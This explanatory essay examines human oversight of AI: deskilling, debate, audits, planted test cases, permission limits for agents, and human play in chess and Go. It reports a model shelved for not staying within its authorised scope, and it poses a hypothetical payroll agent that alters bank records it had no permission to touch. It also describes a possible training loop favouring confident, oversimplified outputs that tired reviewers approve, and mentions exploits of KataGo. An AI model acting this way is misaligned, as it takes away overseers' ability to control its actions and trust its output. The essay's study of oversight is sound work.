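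The trial makes a decline as large as the Polish estimate unlikely for the experienced doctors, but it does not rule out a smaller one, since the confidence interval extends to a drop from 28.3% to about 23%. The two studies also measured different things, and a doctor who had become less careful might miss more small adenomas while still finding most larger polyps. The Norwegian doctors knew the software was gone for good, whereas the Polish doctors kept switching between days with and without it. Together, the studies justify monitoring doctors' unaided performance, but they do not establish that AI makes experienced doctors worse.

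Budzyń and colleagues suggest that trials comparing colonoscopy with and without AI may exaggerate AI's benefit, because doctors who have already worked with AI may do worse without it. Zhou cites a review of 44 trials in which detection rates were 44.7% with AI and 36.7% without. She considers their suggestion hard to support without knowing which doctors in each trial had used AI before.

Laux and Ruschemeier quote a European Parliament opinion, written before any of these studies, with a warning that people working with AI miss opportunities to gain experience and refine their skills. The explanatory passages of the final AI Act omit this warning.

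### Authority and blame

Even a radiologist who recognises the tumour can fail the patient if the hospital requires them to defend every override in writing or judges them by how many scans they clear. Mitchell and colleagues recommend removing targets that discourage scrutiny and choosing overseers who do not benefit when the AI's output is approved.

An overseer without real power can still be useful to an organisation as a "moral crumple zone", taking blame that would otherwise fall on the technology or the company behind it. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish introduced the term in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), borrowing it from the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. One of her cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots had to fly by hand with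 unreliable readings. They made serious mistakes, but in exactly the situation Bainbridge had described, taking over at the worst moment with little information. An account that covers only the pilots' mistakes leaves the designers' choices unexamined.

Ben Green, who studies government algorithms, uses these failures to argue against oversight rules themselves. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he surveyed 41 policies and argued that people are mostly unable to provide the oversight these policies require. In his view, the rules therefore make faulty algorithms look acceptable, because a person is supposedly there to catch errors, and let agencies shift responsibility to that person when something goes wrong. He proposes that an agency first justify using an algorithm at all, then show evidence that its overseers can do their job.

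One might object that without an oversight rule, an agency would use the same algorithm with nobody watching it. This is a good objection if the agency would have adopted the algorithm anyway. But if the promise of oversight made adoption politically possible, the agency might not have adopted the algorithm without it. Nobody seems to have measured how often either happens. Green's demand for evidence applies in both cases, because a useful overseer should be able to pass a test.

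In *Humanwashing*, Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) extend the criticism to the phrase "human in the loop". Humanwashing, like greenwashing, means using such language to make a system look good, in this case without saying what the person does. They argue that the phrase mixes up two kinds of loop. In a control loop, such as that of a remotely operated robot, the person receives information and sends instructions back to the machine. Being "in the loop" among colleagues only means receiving information, usually without having to act. A company can use the phrase in the weaker sense while its customers understand the stronger one. They have not counted how often this happens, and they call for studies of what human reviewers do at work. Meanwhile, they suggest asking what effect the person is supposed to have and whether there is evidence of it.

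Mitchell and colleagues think agents make supervision harder, and sum up their argument as "oversight degrades the overseer". Developers often use people's approval to train and evaluate AI systems. If tired users approve whatever reads fluently, training can favour confident summaries and oversimplified plans, which make careless approval more likely. They present this as a possible feedback loop and do not measure it.

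They also consider the objection that people will adapt, as they did to search engines. They answer that people only have to judge a search engine's results, but have to authorise an agent's actions as they happen. This is a real difference, but it doesn't show that people can't adapt. Some of their evidence is self-reported by users, and the colonoscopy studies suggest that the effect on skill may depend on how people use the AI.

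### When checking is easier than doing

Checking a decision often takes much less ability than making it. Bainbridge's argument shows that supervision is impossible when the two take the same ability, so it does not cover these cases. Finding two whole numbers greater than 1 that multiply to 8,051 takes some work, but anyone can confirm that 83 × 97 is right. A school timetable is hard to construct, but a teacher can easily see whether it puts them in two rooms at once.

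Such checks also let a weaker person overrule a better system without the usual loss of accuracy. Someone who checks a multiplication correctly never rejects a right answer, so the share of correct answers they overrule in the override condition is zero, and they cannot lower accuracy however good the AI becomes. They may not be able to correct a wrong answer, but by rejecting it they can prevent anyone from acting on it.

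Checking an AI's work can be easier than doing the task for one kind of error but not for another. When an AI marks a suspicious spot on a mammogram, the radiologist only has to judge that spot. When it reports that a scan is normal, the radiologist has to search the whole image to be sure, which is the original task. Human review is therefore better suited to catching false alarms than missed tumours.

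Mathematics has gone furthest in making work easier to check than to do. Mathematicians can write a theorem and its proof in a formal language using a program called a proof assistant, such as Lean. A small core part of the program checks that every step follows by fixed rules from definitions, axioms or earlier results. Checking takes no mathematical insight, and it works the same way whether a person or an AI wrote the proof, however strange the proof looks. People can therefore rely on the result even if they could never have found the proof themselves.

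But the software only verifies that the proof proves the theorem as written. People must still check that this is the theorem they meant. For example, the twin prime conjecture is that there are infinitely many pairs of primes that differ by two, such as 11 and 13. A formal version could be that for every number N, there is a prime p greater than N such that p + 2 is also prime. If someone leaves out "greater than N", the statement becomes trivial, because p = 3 works for every N. Lean would correctly accept a one-line proof of that statement, but the conjecture would still be unproven.

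A reader can catch this mistake without understanding any step of a real proof, and the statement is usually far shorter than the proof. In advanced mathematics, though, the statement may rest on many definitions, and a mistake in any of them can change its meaning. Checking them takes a specialist, but it is still easier than refereeing the whole proof. Someone must also check that the proof adds no unproved assumptions, but software can list those.

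In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts written by an unreleased model, many of them with Lean proofs, according to its announcement *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* and The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released*. OpenAI cautioned that the results without formal proofs could contain errors. People checking a manuscript with a Lean proof need to compare the formal statement with the claim in the text. If there is no Lean proof, they have to follow the argument itself, which may take a specialist weeks and becomes harder as the mathematics moves beyond what people know. A correct proof, formal or not, does not establish whether the result is new or interesting.

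Few other fields can state what they want so exactly. Programmers come closest, since they can write tests that a program must pass, but tests cover only the situations that someone thought of. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced developers assumed that an agent's code was correct once it had passed its tests, which is the same mistake as accepting a proof without reading the theorem.

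### AI help for the people who judge AI

AI might help people judge answers that can't be checked exactly. One proposal is debate, in which two AI systems argue for opposite answers and a person who knows less than either decides which is right. Proponents hope that a false claim is easier to expose than to defend, because the opponent can point the judge to the one weak step in a long argument, and the judge then has to check only that step.

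Experiments with human judges give some evidence that debate between models can help people judge answers they can't check themselves. In *Debating with more persuasive LLMs leads to more truthful answers* (Khan et al., 2024), people answered questions about stories they had not read. Two language models with access to the text argued for different answers and could support their claims with verified quotations. The judges were right 88% of the time, compared with 60% when they had no help. An earlier study (Parrish et al., 2022) found no benefit from a single exchange of arguments on hard reading questions, so the format of the debate matters.

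The judges in Khan and colleagues' experiment, however, could have understood the story within an hour if they had been allowed to read it. A judge of superhuman work may be unable to understand the evidence even with unlimited time, so success in the experiment does not establish that people can judge such work.

Other forms of help can make people less useful as overseers. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) reports 35,613 judgements from 416 people on 3,957 questions of the kind involved in overseeing AI, such as whether a model is lying or whether an agent's plan is unsafe. The human answer to each question was the most common answer among three people. Without help, people were right on 62.5% of the questions and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet on 65.3%. People were right and Sonnet wrong on 12.7%, so always picking whichever answer was right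 would have raised accuracy to 78%.

The researchers tried two kinds of help. In one, Sonnet offered three possible answers in random order, each with a short justification, and people picked the final answer. In the other, Google's Gemini divided the question into parts, answered those it was confident about, and left the rest to people.

| Kind of help | People's accuracy where the model was right | People's accuracy where the model was wrong |
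|---|---|---|
| Three possible answers from Sonnet | up 7.3 points | down from 36.7% to 20.6% |
| Question divided into parts by Gemini | up 11.5 points | down from 36.2% to 21.8% |

Overall accuracy hardly changed, falling to 61.7% with the first kind of help and rising to 64.5% with the second. An organisation that measured only overall accuracy would have missed that people lost about two fifths of their ability to correct the model, which is an overseer's main job. It would also have missed that accuracy on detailed, unsafe plans fell from 89.7% to 81.2% with Sonnet's suggestions and to 84.9% with Gemini's.

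One partial explanation is how the help worked. Sonnet's list sometimes had the right answer below a wrong first choice, but people rarely picked it. On a set of questions about deception, they picked it in only 11% of these cases, even though they could not see the ranking. Gemini was meant to leave the uncertain parts to people, but on a set of questions about cultures it filled in 96% of the parts itself, so people mostly reviewed its answers.

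Shi and colleagues caution that their comparison does not establish cause. On two of the eight sets of questions, the comparison models could search the web but the models that gave help could not, which may explain some of the bad advice. The participants were paid online workers, and specialists might resist wrong answers better, as the experienced radiologists did. Still, the results, like those of the earlier fact-checking experiment, give a reason to prefer help that supplies evidence over help that supplies answers.

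### What an effective overseer needs

Sterz and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, propose four conditions for effective oversight. Overseers need enough power over the system and its effects, access to the relevant facts, control over their own attention and conduct, and intentions that fit the role. None of these requires an overseer to be better than the AI at the task. But lacking one can make oversight ineffective even when the others are met, as when a well-informed radiologist lacks the power to recall a patient.

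A common recommendation is to have people commit to an answer before they see the AI's, so that the AI's answer does not become their starting point. This also leaves a record of every disagreement, but it does not necessarily make decisions more accurate. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, clinicians who formed their own opinion first did no better than those who saw the AI's first. People may become attached to an answer they have already given, which could explain why physicians in the skin study so often kept a wrong one.

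Asking people to commit to an answer before they see the AI's does little to raise accuracy when the AI is much better, but it can show whether they contribute anything. If a hospital records the radiologist's answer, the AI's answer and the eventual diagnosis, it can calculate how often the radiologist was right when the AI was wrong, and how often the reverse was true. Answering first also gives the radiologist regular practice at diagnosing without the AI.

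Planted test cases measure alertness more directly. The organisation inserts known errors into the AI's output and counts how many the overseer catches. If it plants 50 among 1,000 ordinary cases and the overseer catches 20, the estimated catch rate is 40%, with a margin of error of about 14 percentage points either way. Without planted cases, an AI that is wrong 1% of the time would make only about ten errors in those 1,000 cases, and nobody would know which cases they were. Mitchell and colleagues suggest responding to missed test cases with a break, a change of task or retraining.

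Bainbridge warned against a related idea, making the computer fail more often to keep operators alert, because the operators would stop trusting it. Telling overseers that some errors are tests, and revealing each one immediately afterwards, should reduce this problem and would also prevent a planted error from reaching a patient. Planting 50 errors also makes errors about six times as common, and people may look harder when they expect to find something. The measured catch rate is therefore likely to be higher than the rate in ordinary work without planted errors.

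An audit lets several experts examine a random sample of decisions with as much time as they need, instead of having one tired person glance at every decision in real time. If they check 300 randomly chosen decisions and find no errors, they can be about 95% confident that the error rate is below 1%. To be equally confident that it is below one in 10,000, they would need to check roughly 30,000 decisions and find no errors. Audits therefore detect common failures well but are likely to miss rare disasters. They also come too late for people the decisions have already harmed, and they work only if the experts can recognise an error when they have time to look.

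Organisations can also monitor overseers, for example by checking whether their reviews get shorter while their approval rate stays the same. But someone who overrules an agent less often may be tired or may have learned that the agent is reliable, and the number of overrulings doesn't distinguish the two. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that such monitoring is workplace surveillance, and that people may change their behaviour to score well on the measure. Planted cases are better evidence because the organisation already knows the right answer.

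Bainbridge suggested that operators preserve their skill by controlling the process by hand for a short time in every shift, or by practising on a simulator if that is impossible. Mitchell and colleagues recommend regular work without AI for the same reason. The Polish study gives some reason to doubt that this is enough. In the later period, the doctors worked without AI in 47% of the examinations the researchers counted, yet their detection rate without it still fell. If the fall reflected a loss of skill or care, plenty of practice without AI did not prevent it. Practice may help more when people find out what they missed, and endoscopists usually do not. Bainbridge's final irony was that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training, because their operators so rarely experience things going wrong.

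### Skill and permission

An AI can do a task very well and still do something that nobody authorised. In September 2026 Reuters reported, in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, that OpenAI had shelved the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra after internal tests in which the model did not reliably stay within the scope of what it was authorised to do. The problem was not a lack of skill, so a higher score on a mathematics or programming test would not have shown that it was fixed.

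Suppose a company asks an agent to fix an error in its payroll software. The agent finds a correct and elegant solution, but changes employees' bank details to make the solution easier to test. Even if nobody at the company is a good enough programmer to judge the solution, they can still see that the agent changed records it had no permission to touch. They need only a list of what it was allowed to do and a reliable record of what it did.

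Supervising an AI's permissions is often easier than supervising its work, and it doesn't necessarily get harder as the AI becomes more skilled. Software can do much of this supervision by blocking actions outside agreed limits. Mitchell and colleagues recommend setting these limits in advance, so that people are asked only about decisions that need judgement. They also recommend comparing an agent's account of its work with the raw log of its actions. People still have to decide what the limits should be, and they will not foresee every case. If an agent is told to "fix the payroll error", for example, it may be unclear whether it can delete an old backup. Someone who knows what the company needs has to decide that, even if the agent is the better programmer.

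## Why people keep doing for pleasure what machines do better

No law requires people to play chess, and in an ordinary game they can no longer improve on an engine's moves. Yet the game is growing quickly. *Chess is booming* (Averre, 2026) reports that Chess.com, the most popular chess site, had 35 million registered accounts in June 2020 and now has more than 277 million. *El 'boom' del ajedrez se mantiene seis años después de la pandemia* (Sastre, 2026) gives the total as 250 million in March, so the site gained about 27 million in the next eight months. These figures don't count players, since people can open several accounts or stop using one. The number of games is better evidence. Users played almost 2.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or about 30 million a day.

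Averre attributes the chess boom to the pandemic, the Netflix series *The Queen's Gambit* and smartphones. AI may have had little to do with it, but the boom happened even though chess engines were already far stronger than any person. Most of the new players are casual. Viswanathan Anand, a five-time world champion who is now deputy president of the international chess federation, FIDE, told Averre that many have never been inside a chess club and play a couple of games a day on their phones.

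Spectators also prefer to watch people. Chess engines have their own tournaments, and Chess.com streamed one for a month in 2018. *Can Chess Survive Artificial Intelligence?* (Wilkenfeld, 2019) describes how the engines were still playing that November while the chess world watched Magnus Carlsen defend his title in London. Engines also helped create the audience for human chess. Steinar Gunderson, who built a popular site for following Carlsen's games, told Wilkenfeld that chess on Norwegian television needed computer analysis to make the drama visible. Anand says that even casual fans want to know who the best player is, and they plainly mean the best human player.

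The figures for Go are older and weaker. In 2016 the International Go Federation estimated that more than 20 million people played, most of them in East Asia. AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol that year, so the estimate can't show whether participation rose or fell afterwards. In *8 years later*, Lee (2024) wrote that Go became even more popular in Korea after the match. But he gave no figures, his article appeared on Google's own website, and the rise may not have lasted.

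### Why a better machine need not spoil a game

The philosopher Bernard Suits, in *The Grasshopper* (1978), defined playing a game as "the voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles". A game in this sense has a goal, rules that forbid the most efficient ways of reaching it, and players who accept those rules for the sake of playing. Golfers, for example, could most easily get the ball into the hole by carrying it there, but they accept the rule that they must hit it with a club because otherwise there would be no game.

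A chess engine is a very efficient way to reach checkmate, so the rule against using one works like golf's rule against carrying the ball to the hole. If players value reaching the goal within the rules, and an engine makes that goal easier only for someone who breaks them, then the engine doesn't take away anything the players wanted. For the same reason, cars did not make running races pointless.

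The argument depends on what players value. Some people study a game mainly to find the best moves, and an engine can do that better than they can. Suits's definition also doesn't explain why anyone enjoys a game.

Self-determination theory, which the psychologists Edward Deci and Richard Ryan developed, suggests an explanation. It holds that people are better motivated when an activity meets three needs: competence (feeling able to master a challenge), autonomy (acting by their own choice) and relatedness (connection with other people). Online chess can meet all three, because players choose their own moves and play against another person who is trying to beat them.

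Whether a game satisfies the need for competence depends heavily on the opponent. Under the Elo system, which most chess ratings follow, a player rated D points below an opponent expects to score 1/(1 + 10^(D/400)) points per game, where a win counts as one and a draw as a half. Equally rated players each expect half a point. Someone rated 800 points lower expects about 0.01, or roughly one win in a hundred games. Chess sites pair people of similar strength, so a beginner can win as often as a master, and engines that would beat them both don't change how often either wins.

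This also suggests that the world's best player has the most to lose when machines overtake people, because club players already know that thousands of people play better than they do.

### What people give up to stay in control

Economists have measured how much people will pay to make a decision themselves. In *The Control Premium* (2014), Owens, Grossman and Fackler asked participants to bet on either themselves or a partner to answer a quiz question correctly. Participants bet on themselves 64.9% of the time, but would have done so only 56.4% of the time if they had cared only about money and followed their own estimates of each person's chances. The average participant gave up 8–15% of expected earnings to keep control. In *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights* (2014), Bartling, Fehr and Herz found that a large majority of their participants also valued the right to decide beyond what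 it earned them.

A premium of this size would not keep many people in charge of a task that an AI does much better. Suppose an AI answers 95% of questions correctly and people earn money for each right answer. Someone willing to give up 15% of their expected earnings to stay in charge would still hand over the task if their own accuracy was below about 81% (0.85 × 95%). The partners in the quiz experiment were people, so the premium for not relying on a machine might be larger or smaller.

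Chess players give up far more by choosing their own moves. An amateur who let an engine choose every move would beat nearly every other amateur, yet most refuse. A wish to control the result doesn't easily explain this, since the engine would get a better result. They want to play the game themselves, as we would expect from Suits's definition.

### How players keep the machine out

FIDE's rules for in-person games forbid players to use notes or outside advice, or to bring in electronic devices without the arbiter's approval. Correspondence players made the opposite choice when they allowed engines, and almost every game in their championships is now a draw.

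The ban is much harder to enforce online, where anyone can run an engine on a second screen. Nate Morse, an American Go teacher, told the game designer Frank Lantz that cheating with AI is "really prevalent" in online Go. A site can look for cheats by comparing players' moves with an engine's, but strong or lucky players sometimes find the same moves. Suppose 1,000 of 100,000 players cheat, and a test catches 80% of them but also flags 0.2% of honest players. It will flag 800 cheats and 198 honest people, so about one accusation in five will be false. The site can lower this share by requiring stronger evidence, but it will then catch fewer cheats.

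A ban on help during the game also leaves players free to prepare with engines beforehand. Bobby Fischer, the world champion in the early 1970s, proposed a variant that makes much of this preparation useless by randomising where the pieces behind the pawns start. The two bishops must stand on squares of different colours, which allows 4 × 4 = 16 arrangements. The queen can then go on any of the six remaining squares, and the two knights can be placed on the remaining five in 10 ways. The king must stand between the rooks, so there is only one way to fill the last three squares. That gives 16 × 6 × 10 = 960 starting positions, too many for anyone to memorise long openings for each.

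Handicaps give people a chance against a machine. In Go, players win by surrounding more of the board than their opponent. Black moves first, so White normally receives about 7.5 points in compensation, called komi. Changing the komi is an easy way to balance a game between unequal players. When Morse practises against KataGo, a free engine that many players study with, he plays Black and also gives himself 35 points of komi. In a traditional handicap game, Black instead places two or more stones on the board before White's first move.

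### Shin Jin-seo against KataGo

In July 2026 Shin Jin-seo of South Korea, the world's top-ranked Go player, played KataGo in a three-game match in Seoul, held to mark ten years since Lee's match against AlphaGo. Shin had a two-stone handicap, meaning he placed two stones before KataGo's first move, and KataGo received only half a point of komi. Together this gave him a lead of about 18 points. According to Son, a reporter for a Korean newspaper, Shin chose two stones because he thought people "simply cannot beat AI in an even game", while three would favour him. Shin won two of the three games, according to International Business Times Australia's *World No. 1 Shin Jin-seo Beats AI KataGo 2-1*.

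| Game | Date | Winner | Margin | Moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17 July | KataGo | Shin resigned | 245 |
| 2 | 19 July | Shin | 4.5 points | 290 |
| 3 | 21 July | Shin | 11.5 points | 221 |

Shin planned to avoid fighting and protect his lead. In the first game, KataGo's second move approached one of his corner stones from an unusual distance. Shin thought the move may have lost KataGo about a point, but said it made a month of preparation useless. According to Morse, he then played too defensively and later attacked too much to compensate. On move 103 he tried to split two groups of white stones, and the estimated chances favoured KataGo for the first time. He was almost 29 points behind when he resigned, with nearly two hours left on his clock.

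In the second game, KataGo began the flying knife, one of the longest and most complicated standard sequences in Go, and Shin followed it from memory for more than 50 moves without a mistake. This settled a quarter of the board, according to Korea JoongAng Daily, and left less room for him to lose his lead. Morse explained to Lantz that KataGo chooses moves without information about whether its opponent has memorised a sequence. The flying knife is extremely hard to work out during a game, but Shin had studied it for years, so it was a poor choice against him. Shin later abandoned his plan to avoid fighting and cut a large white group in two with move 102. He said afterwards that he made the cut only because he had enough time left.

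The third game was his most convincing. He concentrated on securing territory, and his estimated chance of winning never fell below 95%, as The Korea Times reported. He lost only about seven points of his lead over the whole game, and Morse thinks he gave up some of them to keep the position simple.

The result surprised many Go experts, who had thought even one win would be a success. Some analysts had suggested that a person might need a six-stone handicap. Morse says FineArt, another strong engine, wins about 90% of its casual games against professionals at two stones. If Shin had only a 10% chance in each game, he would win at least two out of three about 3% of the time (3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³). So either he was very lucky or his chance of winning each game in this match was much better than 10%.

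They were probably better. The professionals who play FineArt get one minute per move, while Shin had five hours per game, then 30 seconds a move. KataGo had 20 seconds a move and could not calculate during Shin's turn, according to the Chinese newspaper report *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (羊城晚报, 2026).

KataGo's settings also helped Shin. It has a mode for handicap games, in which it plays risky moves that an equal opponent would punish but a weaker one may not. The developers trained this mode by having a version of KataGo that could look at many continuations play against one that could look at fewer. Morse said that some of these features were turned down for the match, and thinks KataGo might have won the second game with them on. Shin also remarked that KataGo took no desperate risks even when it was behind. The sponsors hope to hold a match every year and to make the settings harder.

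Shin told reporters that he still wasn't confident he could consistently beat KataGo with a two-stone advantage, and that his win did not compare with Lee's single victory over AlphaGo on even terms.

The match still worked as a contest because the handicap made the result uncertain, whereas KataGo would have been certain to win an even game. Fans also cared how Shin won. Researchers had earlier found that KataGo misjudged certain nested groups of stones, which allowed much weaker players to beat it. Its developers have since trained it on such positions, so the trick would probably have failed, but Morse said it would have been "lame" for Shin even to try. People wanted to see him beat KataGo at Go, and exploiting a fault would have been the kind of efficient means that Suits thought games exclude.

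### What some players lost

Lee retired in 2019, three years after his defeat. He told the Yonhap news agency that even if he became the number one player, there was "an entity that cannot be defeated". In 2026 he gave MIT Technology Review another reason for his disappointment, according to extracts in a forum thread (Matovic, *Article*, 2026). He said he had learned Go as an art, but "if you copy your moves from an answer key, that's no longer art."

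Banning engines during play does not answer Lee's complaint. He says that players before AI were looking for something greater than a win. If part of the point was to discover how Go should be played, he has lost something now that machines are far ahead of people in working that out, even if every opponent follows the rules. In 2024 he spoke more cheerfully and welcomed how much students can learn from games played by AI, but a better education for students does not replace what he lost.

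Morse disagrees with seeing Go as an answer sheet. He told Lantz that this is the most "toxic" way to think of the game, which he described as an exploration that two players share. He worries that weaker players have become too confident that a move is right because KataGo agrees with it. When he was learning, he had to guess what had gone wrong and try something else in the next game. He believes weaker players can ignore AI and still have a good time.

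KataGo's answers are also open to dispute. Morse estimates that it is within one stone, or about 14 points, of perfect play, and Shin has sometimes pointed out recommendations he believes are mistakes. But few people can find such mistakes. Morse also took up Go after Lee's defeat, so he never had the experience that Lee misses.

Other players have responded differently. One of the strongest male Go players said AI stops him from being arrogant and gives him "a reason to keep improving". Another player said she used to find the moves of leading men intimidating, but now knows from AI analysis that these men make mistakes too.

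A common complaint in chess is that games have become too alike. Wilkenfeld reported that top grandmasters may prepare the first fifteen moves or more in advance. Judit Polgár, once ranked eighth in the world, told him she often had creative ideas that the computer showed were "not necessarily good ones". Such ideas were playable when opponents had to refute them during the game, but they disappear from serious play once players have refuted them at home with engines.

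Players also complain about draws. All twelve regular games of the 2018 world championship match were drawn, which had never happened before. Engines are probably not the main cause. Players already worried about draws in the 1920s, and an analysis that Wilkenfeld cites found that draws had become up to three times as common since 1850 but had declined slightly since about 1990, when engines were becoming useful. However, the analysis covers many players over a long period, so it could miss an increase among the very best.

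Morse sees the opposite change in Go. Before AI, he says, players had to memorise many long opening sequences. They learned from AI that they can often leave a sequence early because of what is happening elsewhere on the board, so professionals now rely more on principles. This is one teacher's impression, but it suggests that engines do not make openings uniform in every game.

### Whether the argument carries over to paid work

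Professional chess is a useful test because players may not use engines during a game but may use them to prepare. Players had little choice about preparing with engines once their rivals did. Polgár said that by the early 2000s, anyone who did not use an engine was falling behind. Wilkenfeld describes elite players who run engines around the clock and spend much of their working life comparing the results. Some may enjoy this, but they can't give it up and stay competitive.

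In most paid work, no rule stops competitors from using AI, and customers may not care how the work was made. Suppose an illustrator earns $500 for a picture that takes ten hours by hand, and someone using AI can make an equally good one in two. If competition brings the price down to $100, an illustrator who still works by hand earns $10 an hour instead of $50. Illustrators may enjoy working by hand enough to continue in their spare time, but few could live on that income.

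Using AI can also change how people feel about the work. In *If ChatGPT can do it, where is my creativity?*, 225 university students did a creative writing task with or without ChatGPT and answered surveys before and after. Those who used it wrote more creatively with less effort, but they enjoyed and valued the task less. Someone who writes stories for fun would have little reason to accept that exchange, though an employer might.

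How people use AI affects how they feel about their work. Penn State describes an experiment in which about 270 professionals in human resources, communications and management did writing tasks similar to their daily work, both by hand and with AI. When they passively generated and copied the AI's answers, their sense of owning the work fell by nearly 20% and their sense that it was meaningful fell by 10%. The experiment measured self-reported feelings after short tasks, not the effects of working this way for a year. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence Usage on Affective Work Well-Being*, which applies self-determination theory to offices, cites studies in which employees found work more satisfying when they took an active part in decisions and remained accountable for the outcome.

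AI can weaken people's reasons for doing a job well even if they enjoy it as much as before. *Better Technology, Worse Motivation* (Chen, Gong and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment with professional illustrators. AI sped up their early progress but sharply reduced what they gained from further effort, and a significant number accepted a worse final picture to save time.

This can be a sensible choice. Suppose an illustrator keeps working as long as another hour adds at least 5 points to a picture's quality. Working by hand, they add 30, 20, 15, 10 and 5 points in successive hours and less after that, so they stop after five hours with a score of 80. With AI, they add 60 points in the first hour and would add only 4 in the second, so they stop after one hour with a score of 60. The illustrator saves four hours, but the customer gets a worse picture. A customer who wants the better picture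 could pay more for quality, provided they can recognise it.

Employers have their own reason to leave people some of the interesting work. *Designing human and generative AI collaboration* warns managers that giving people a passive role in the early stages of creative work can reduce both their satisfaction and the quality of the result. Stronger writers may be affected more than weaker ones. But if AI working alone came to produce better texts, an employer who cared only about the texts would no longer have this reason to keep people involved.

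The argument from games does apply where customers pay for a person's performance. Shin earned 250 million won (about $168,000) and a car from the match, although KataGo could have played better Go against itself. His sponsors wanted to see what a person could do. Some people value live music or handmade furniture for similar reasons. This demand can support people who are famous or whose customers care who did the work, but the growth of chess is poor evidence that it could support most workers, because almost all of those 277 million accounts belong to people who aren't paid to play.

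In *The Grasshopper*, Suits imagines a Utopia where machines can do everything and people have all they need. One man builds houses anyway because he misses having something to do. Suits argues that the man is playing a game, since he could have a house without building it. The book ends with the fear that such people might decide a life of games was hardly worth living. A rule against machines could make building a house a challenge again, but people still wouldn't need the house.

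## How to build a strong AI that a weaker partner can work with

Chess players who copy an engine's move often can't follow it up. The engine picks the move that leads to the best result if good moves come after it, and the player may not find them. *Designing Skill-Compatible AI* (Hamade, McIlroy-Young and colleagues, 2024) compares engines and ordinary players to speakers of two dialects who often can't understand each other.

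Suppose a player has to choose between two moves. Move A gives a 90% chance of winning if the player then finds the only good follow-up, and 30% if they miss it. Move B gives 75% with the best follow-up and 55% otherwise. An engine recommends A, because 90% is more than 75%. But this player would find the right follow-up only 40% of the time after A, compared with 90% of the time after B. Their real chances are:

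- A: 0.4 × 90% + 0.6 × 30% = 54%
- B: 0.9 × 75% + 0.1 × 55% = 73%

The second-best move, B, is therefore better for this player by 19 points. For a player who always finds the follow-up to B, A would be the right advice only if they also found the follow-up to A more than 75% of the time.

To give such advice, an assistant has to judge positions well and predict what its partner will do. Engines have judged positions well for decades, but they are poor at predicting a partner's moves.

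### Predicting the human move

One way to imitate a weak chess player is to weaken a strong engine, as Lichess does for people who play against the computer. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg tested this method by counting how often each program chose the move a person had played. They used Lichess games between players in the same 100-point rating band, from 1100 to 1900. They left out opening moves, which people often memorize, and moves made with less than 30 seconds on the clock.

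Versions of Stockfish that searched to different depths matched between 33% and 41% of human moves. The strongest versions best predicted the moves of players at almost every level, including weak ones. An engine that searches fewer moves ahead makes more mistakes, but not the same ones people make. Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine that works like AlphaZero, matched up to 46%. Stopping its training early made it weaker, but each version still predicted players of all levels about equally well.

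McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg then built Maia, which has the same kind of neural network as Leela but learns from human games. It predicts the next human move, good or bad. They trained nine versions, one for each rating band, on 12 million games each. Maia matched between 46% and 53% of moves, and each version did best on players close to the rating it had learned from.

Maia chooses its move without searching ahead. Search gives an engine much of its strength, but adding even a little search to Maia made its predictions 5 to 10 points less accurate. Maia also predicted large mistakes better than Leela did, which matters in the example above because the advice depends on how likely the player is to make a mistake.

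Because the nine versions learned separately, their predictions could be inconsistent. They might predict that players rated 1300 and 1500 find a move that players rated 1400 miss. *Maia-2* (Tang, Jiao and colleagues, 2024) replaced the nine versions with a single program that takes both players' ratings as input. The predicted chance of the correct move rose steadily with the player's rating in 1% of positions with the original Maia and 27% with Maia-2, so even the newer program is inconsistent in most positions.

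*Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) introduced Maia-3, which represents each of the board's 64 squares separately, and compared it with earlier programs on 884,049 positions from fast Lichess games. Parameters are the adjustable numbers in a neural network, so their number gives a rough idea of its size.

| Program | Parameters | Human moves predicted |
|---|---|---|
| Maia (version closest to the player's rating) | 92 million | 51.6% |
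| Maia-2 | 23 million | 52.0% |
| Allie, with search | 355 million | 55.9% |
| Maia-3 | 79 million | 57.1% |

The comparison probably understates Maia-2's accuracy, because Maia-2 was trained on slower games. Maia-3 also receives the previous seven positions, while Maia-2 receives only the current one. Still, a version of Maia-3 with just 5 million parameters reached 55.4%, so size does not explain the improvement. No program could reach 100%, because two people with the same rating often play different moves in the same position.

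Allie, the runner-up, also imitates how long people think and when they resign. It searches more in positions where a person would think longer. *Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search* (2024) reports that in online games against people rated from 1000 to 2600, Allie's strength differed from theirs by only 49 rating points on average. A player rated 49 points above an opponent would expect to score about 57% of the points.

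### Two games for unequal partners

Maia can predict a weak player's move, but it plays no better than the people it imitates. Hamade and colleagues therefore combined such predictions with strong play. They wanted an agent whose position a much weaker player could take over at any moment and still do well. They tested for this in two team versions of chess, in which each team has a strong program and a weak one.

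In the tag-team game, a fair coin flip before each move determines which partner makes it, and the partners may not consult each other. Hamade and colleagues compare this to a self-driving car that may have to hand control to its driver at any time.

In hand-and-brain, the strong partner (the brain) names a type of piece, such as a knight, and the weak partner (the hand) chooses a move with a piece of that type. This is closer to software that narrows a list of stocks for a person to pick from. People also play hand-and-brain with each other, and the grandmaster Hikaru Nakamura has said that when his hand is a weaker player, he often aims for a worse move that suits his partner better.

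The weak player was the version of Maia trained on players rated 1100, who are better than about 20% of Lichess users. The opposing team had the same weak player, with Leela as its strong partner. Any difference in results therefore came from the strong partners. Hamade and colleagues built three agents to compete with Leela:

- The tree agent is Maia with search added. It looks ahead by imagining that everyone plays like Maia, and it uses no strong engine at all.
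- The expector agent uses a strong engine to evaluate positions and Maia to predict the weak players' moves. It chooses the move with the best average result over the next two moves.
- The attuned agent is a copy of Leela with extra training on 10,000 games in which Leela and Maia played as partners.

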